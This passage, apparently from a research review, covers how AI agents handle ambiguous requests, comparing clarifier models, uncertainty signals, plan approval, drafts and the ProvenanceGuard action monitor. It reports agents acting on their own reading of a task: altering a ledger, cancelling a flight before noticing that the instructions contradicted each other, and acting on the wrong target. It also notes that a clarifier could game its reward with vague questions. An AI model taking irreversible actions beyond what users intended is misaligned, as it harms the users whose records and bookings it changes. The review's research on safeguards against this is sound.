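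Dependence on a simulated user is a more serious problem. Replacing GPT-4o as the simulated user with a 7-billion-parameter model made little difference, but with a 3-billion-parameter model, the trained model asked about only 46% of ambiguous queries. In a check of eight conversations, the smaller simulated user's reply matched its intended meaning only once. When asked which expense it meant, for example, it named research and development instead of selling and administrative costs. Real users also give wrong or confused answers, and nobody has tested how well the method works when they do. *SWE-Clar* (2026), a newer test in which coding agents question a simulated client before building software, adds a supervisor model to review the client's replies.

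CIGAsk also needs the correct answer to each query and a label for whether the query is ambiguous. Both are available for short factual questions but would be harder to supply for an agent's long task.

### A second model that asks on the agent's behalf

The June 2026 paper on customer-service agents by Deng and colleagues doesn't need ambiguity labels. A separate model, the clarifier, reads the result of each tool call and either asks the user a question or lets the agent continue. Its reward measures how much the exchange raises the probability of a written statement of the user's true goal:

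reward = average log-probability of the goal's words after the reply − the same average before the question

The clarifier scores zero if it doesn't ask a question, and it can score below zero if it asks a needless one, because irrelevant conversation can make the goal harder to predict.

During training, the simulated user answers only specific, relevant questions. If it revealed the goal whenever the clarifier asked anything, the clarifier could earn the reward with vague questions.

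The trained clarifier has 1.7 billion parameters. Across five agents, it raised average success from 23.6% with no questions to 27.3%, and it asked 1.2 questions per task. With an untrained clarifier of 8 billion parameters, which asked 2.6 questions per task, average success was 23.0%, slightly lower than with no questions. But the two clarifiers did equally well when the agent was DeepSeek-V3.2, although the trained one asked about a quarter as many questions.

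Missing information was also a small part of the problem in this test. One of the agents succeeded 15.4% of the time without questions, 17.8% with the trained clarifier, and only 18% when it had the user's full goal from the start. So the clarifier closed most of the gap caused by missing details, but the agent still failed more than four tasks in five for other reasons.

These results measure completed tasks, so they don't show how well the clarifier separates clear requests from unclear ones. The clarifier also runs only after a tool call. It could have asked the ledger owner a question after the agent opened the two records, but if an agent's first call sends a payment, the question will come too late to stop it.

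### Asking the agent how unclear the request is

Both rewards depend on information that only the experimenter has, so an agent can't calculate them during a real task. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested a signal that needs no training. At every step, the agent writes down two numbers between 0 and 1:

- request uncertainty, which is 0 if the request has exactly one correct interpretation and 1 if critical details are missing
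- action confidence, which is the agent's confidence that its next action will help complete the task

If request uncertainty reaches 0.5, the agent must ask for clarification.

A single confidence score can't show why an agent is unsure. An agent shopping for a shirt might be unsure because there are hundreds of similar shirts or because the user never mentioned a colour, and it needs to ask the user a question only in the second case.

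Matsnev removed details from half the tasks in two simulated environments, an online shop and a household. "Put a mug on the desk" might become "put a mug somewhere". Each model attempted about 100 tasks in each environment. In the table, "caught" is the share of unclear tasks on which the agent asked for clarification, and "needed" is the share of its requests that came on unclear tasks.

| Model | Shopping: caught | Shopping: needed | Household: caught | Household: needed |
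|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11% | 27% | 48% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 70% | 55% | 93% | 59% |
| GLM-4.7 | 83% | 69% | 61% | 74% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 51% | 50% | 74% | 56% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26% | 25% | 73% | 71% |

The models did better when they reported the two numbers separately than when they reported a single confidence score. On a score that combines the two measures in the same way as Ask-F1, they averaged 0.46 on shopping and 0.68 on household tasks with separate numbers, compared with 0.18 and 0.39 with a single one.

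The signal is still weak. Since half the tasks were unclear, an agent that asked about every task would catch every unclear one and be right half the time, for a score of 0.67. The models did much worse than that on shopping tasks and only slightly better on household tasks. When GPT-5.1 asked about a shopping task, the task was usually clear.

The extra instructions may also distract the agent from its work. Average success across all the tests was 28.6% with a single confidence score and 27.0% with both numbers, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-5.1's success rate fell more on a set of simulated websites, from 32% to 19%. In runs where the two-number agent failed and the single-score agent succeeded, Matsnev found that the two-number agent often spent much of its reasoning on whether the request was clear and then gave little thought to the action.

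Matsnev concludes that models should learn to make this distinction in training, and cites a 3-billion-parameter model that Suri and colleagues trained to clarify. Its clarification accuracy rose from 36.5% to 65.2%.

### One agent to find gaps and another to write code

Another way to stop the search for gaps from competing with the task is to give the search to a separate agent. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) tested this on programming issues with details removed. One agent watched the run for missing information while another explored the project and edited the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair resolved 69.4% of the issues, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask questions.

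A developer's summary, *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), reports that an agent that could not ask questions resolved 54.8% of the issues, while one that received the full descriptions resolved 70.4%. The pair therefore recovered nearly all of the loss.

The Claude pair resolved 69.4% of the issues without asking about all of them. It asked no questions on 31% of the issues and resolved 77% of those, almost exactly the same share as the agent that couldn't ask. These figures imply that questions raised the success rate on the remaining issues from about 44% to 66%. A pair running on the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 also resolved 69.4%, but it asked on 87% of issues and averaged 8.7 questions per task. The Claude pair averaged 3.1 questions on the issues where it asked.

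The pair also asked its questions earlier than the single agent. It asked 42% of them early in the run and 43% in the middle, while the single agent asked 44% of its questions late, when it may already have done work based on a guess.

This is the strongest result for any of the questioning methods on realistic work, but every issue in the test was missing something, so the result doesn't show how often the pair would interrupt a user whose request was complete. The agent looking for gaps also reads the same request as the agent doing the work. It can notice a missing detail, but if "reconcile" seems to have only one meaning, both agents may misread it.

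### Restating the goal

A simpler check is for the agent to say what it is about to do and wait for a reply. This works only if the restatement shows how the agent has interpreted the task. "I will reconcile the March supplier payments" repeats the ambiguous word "reconcile", so the owner would agree to it. The owner would probably have objected if the agent had said, "I will change the ledger until it matches the bank statement."

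There seems to be no published experiment on how often people catch a misreading this way. In Mehta's test, nobody read what the agents wrote.

### Keeping a log of assumptions

An agent can also log its assumptions as it works. This avoids interrupting the user, who can review the log at a convenient time.

Matsnev's experiments offer indirect evidence that a written record helps the agent itself. One version kept the agent's confidence and its explanation in the conversation, while another removed them after each step. Keeping them raised the average score for asking at the right time from 0.39 to 0.50 on household tasks and from 0.18 to 0.21 on shopping tasks. The agent is apparently more likely to ask about a doubt it can reread.

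The evidence that logs help people is weaker. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, an interface that listed an agent's assumptions made people faster at finding errors but hardly more accurate. Where an assumption appears probably matters too. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* counts an assumption as stated if it appears anywhere in the agent's answer, but these answers are typically long, and a user could easily miss an assumption several pages in.

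The main weakness is that an agent can only log the assumptions it notices. The ledger agent might have logged its assumption that the second £1,800 payment was a duplicate, but not its assumption that "reconcile" meant "correct".

### Approving a plan

Many coding agents can present a plan and wait for approval before changing anything. Some evidence suggests that people use this opportunity, since users in the *SWE-chat* logs interrupted unusually often just as Claude Code finished a plan.

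A plan can reveal a misread goal better than requests to approve individual actions. If the ledger agent had asked permission for each edit, the owner would have seen four corrections that each looked reasonable. A plan to "remove all differences between the ledger and the bank statement" would have shown the owner what the edits were meant to achieve.

But agents often leave out the parts that would expose a mistake. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compared what agents worked out during their runs with what a good plan should contain. The table shows the share of expected points each agent covered, averaged over six models.

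| Agent | Where to make the change | How to make it | Constraints and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 80% | 65% | 42% |
| Codex | 66% | 49% | 37% |
| OpenCode | 44% | 31% | 25% |

A reviewer can spot a wrong file name in a plan more easily than a missing constraint, such as an instruction to leave existing entries alone. The agents did better on the intent and scope of a task than on technical details such as code structure, which suggests that plans may be more useful for catching large misreadings than small ones.

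Approval also does little when the user can't judge the plan. In Monospace Mentor's *AI can be a great help in doing the wrong thing well* (2026), the developer Jochen Lillich describes losing a day's work this way in August. After Lillich connected a small side project to the streaming service Twitch, the coding agent proposed a follow-up task to make the connection more resilient. The task description mentioned a "durable subscription ownership record" and a "safe cleanup tombstone". Lillich didn't understand the description, but he liked the idea of resilience and approved the task.

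The first attempt took hours, and a separate agent judged the result too flawed to save. Lillich then told the agent to split the task into smaller pieces. The second attempt seemed to succeed. It came with many tests and handled very unlikely situations, such as Twitch issuing an access token that the application then failed to store. Lillich had to ask whether the code was useful enough to justify maintaining it before the agent concluded that it was not.

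Breaking the work into smaller pieces made it easier to complete the wrong task. The first review also checked the work for flaws without checking the goal. One developer's account can't show how often such approvals go wrong, but it shows why a plan should describe the result in terms the user can judge. Lillich could have assessed "I will add several hundred lines of code to handle a rare failure" without knowing how Twitch manages subscriptions.

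People may also approve plans out of habit. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, most developers who reviewed code closely still often approved some types of action without checking them carefully. If nearly every plan is fine, users have little reason to keep reading closely. Asking for approval only before actions with serious consequences would help, though no study cited here has measured how quickly people's attention fades.

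### Starting with a draft or a reversible action

A user may not know what they want until they see something. *Asuka-Bench*, a test of agents that build websites, starts from this premise. The agent builds a first version, a second model tries it in a browser, and a third turns the results into user feedback for the next round. A draft can reveal a requirement that no question at the start would have uncovered.

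Drafts work best when the agent can make one with little effort and without affecting anything else. The ledger agent could have edited a copy of the ledger. The owner would still have received the wrong work, but the original entries would have been intact.

Agents can't be relied on to take this precaution themselves. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five set-ups of OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex on 69 families of tasks in running and maintaining software systems. The tests varied how clear the request was, how clearly it identified its target, and how much damage the action could do. Signs of greater potential damage had only a weak effect on what the agents did. Agents acted on the wrong target mainly because the request had left the target ambiguous.

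It is therefore safer for the harness to enforce the precaution. It can give the agent a copy to work on, or hold back deletions, payments and messages until a person approves them. It can also make the agent do the irreversible parts last. This order would have helped in the *AgentAbstain* task where seven models cancelled a flight before detecting that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

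These steps limit the damage from a misreading and give the user a chance to notice it, but they don't correct it, and someone still has to look at the draft. None of these sources measures how many misreadings users catch from drafts compared with plans or questions.

### Tracing each action back to the request

Provenance analysis traces where something came from. She and colleagues apply it to agents with a system called ProvenanceGuard, which checks each tool call before it takes effect. It ignores calls that only read information. For the rest, a language model works through three stages:

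1. Does the tool suit the step the agent is trying to carry out? A tool that sends money fails if the step is to request money.
2. Does each value come from the request or from earlier results? A payment of $1,700 passes if the user owes two months' rent at $850 a month. Text that the agent is meant to compose, such as the body of an email, is exempt.
3. Does the context support only one action? If the user wrote "handle it", both paying and rejecting a request would fit, so the system blocks the payment.

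In the third stage, the model doesn't see the action that the agent proposed. Otherwise it might simply find reasons to support it.

The researchers compared this with two single-prompt methods. One prompt asked a model whether the action matched the user's intent, and the other explained all three provenance checks. The table shows averages over 11 models.

| | Simple judge | Provenance checks in one prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
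|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions missed, Agent-SafetyBench | 44.3% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
| Wrong actions missed, WorkBench | 32.4% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| Correct runs interrupted, Agent-SafetyBench | 10.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Successful runs interrupted, WorkBench | 31.2% | 36.8% | 13.0% |

The system missed almost nothing on the Agent-SafetyBench tasks, most of which involved unclear requests. This is the best result for any safeguard aimed directly at silent resolution. The checks cost about one cent per case with commercial models and add a few seconds of delay.

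On WorkBench, which has a broader mix of mistakes, the strongest models gained nothing from ProvenanceGuard. GPT-5 missed 2% of wrong actions as a simple judge and 7% with ProvenanceGuard, a difference that could be chance. The figure for interrupting correct runs on Agent-SafetyBench is also uncertain because there were only 34 correct runs. Runs in both tests averaged about two steps, so the results may not carry over to tasks with hundreds of actions.

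ProvenanceGuard also relies on the agent's own plan to identify the current step. In the ledger example, the third stage might detect that "reconcile" could mean either listing the differences or correcting them. But if the agent's plan describes the step as "remove the duplicate payment", deleting the entry is the only action that fits, and the system may allow it. She and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong plan can justify an action. They use the agent's plan anyway because inferring a separate one would take longer and might introduce new misreadings.

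The user also has to approve or reject each blocked action. At WorkBench's rate, the system would interrupt about one successful run in eight, although some of those interruptions may have been reasonable because the task instructions were unclear.

### Gaps that appear only during the work

A check at the start will miss gaps that become visible only when the agent opens a file or queries a database, as happens on HiL-Bench. Trinh and colleagues argue that an agent's ability to recognise such gaps and ask for help now depends on the whole system, including the harness, and not just on the model.

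How long an agent can wait for missing information depends on what is missing. Gulati and colleagues found that details about inputs, such as which file to use, remained useful until about halfway through a run, but information about the goal lost nearly all its value after the first 10%, except on programming tasks. An agent should therefore settle the goal before doing any work that depends on it, and can leave smaller questions until they come up.

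An agent can often learn enough to ask a good question without committing to one reading of the task. Before step 4, the ledger agent could have written: "The ledger and the bank statement differ by £2,340 because of four payments. Do you want a list of them, or should I change the ledger?"
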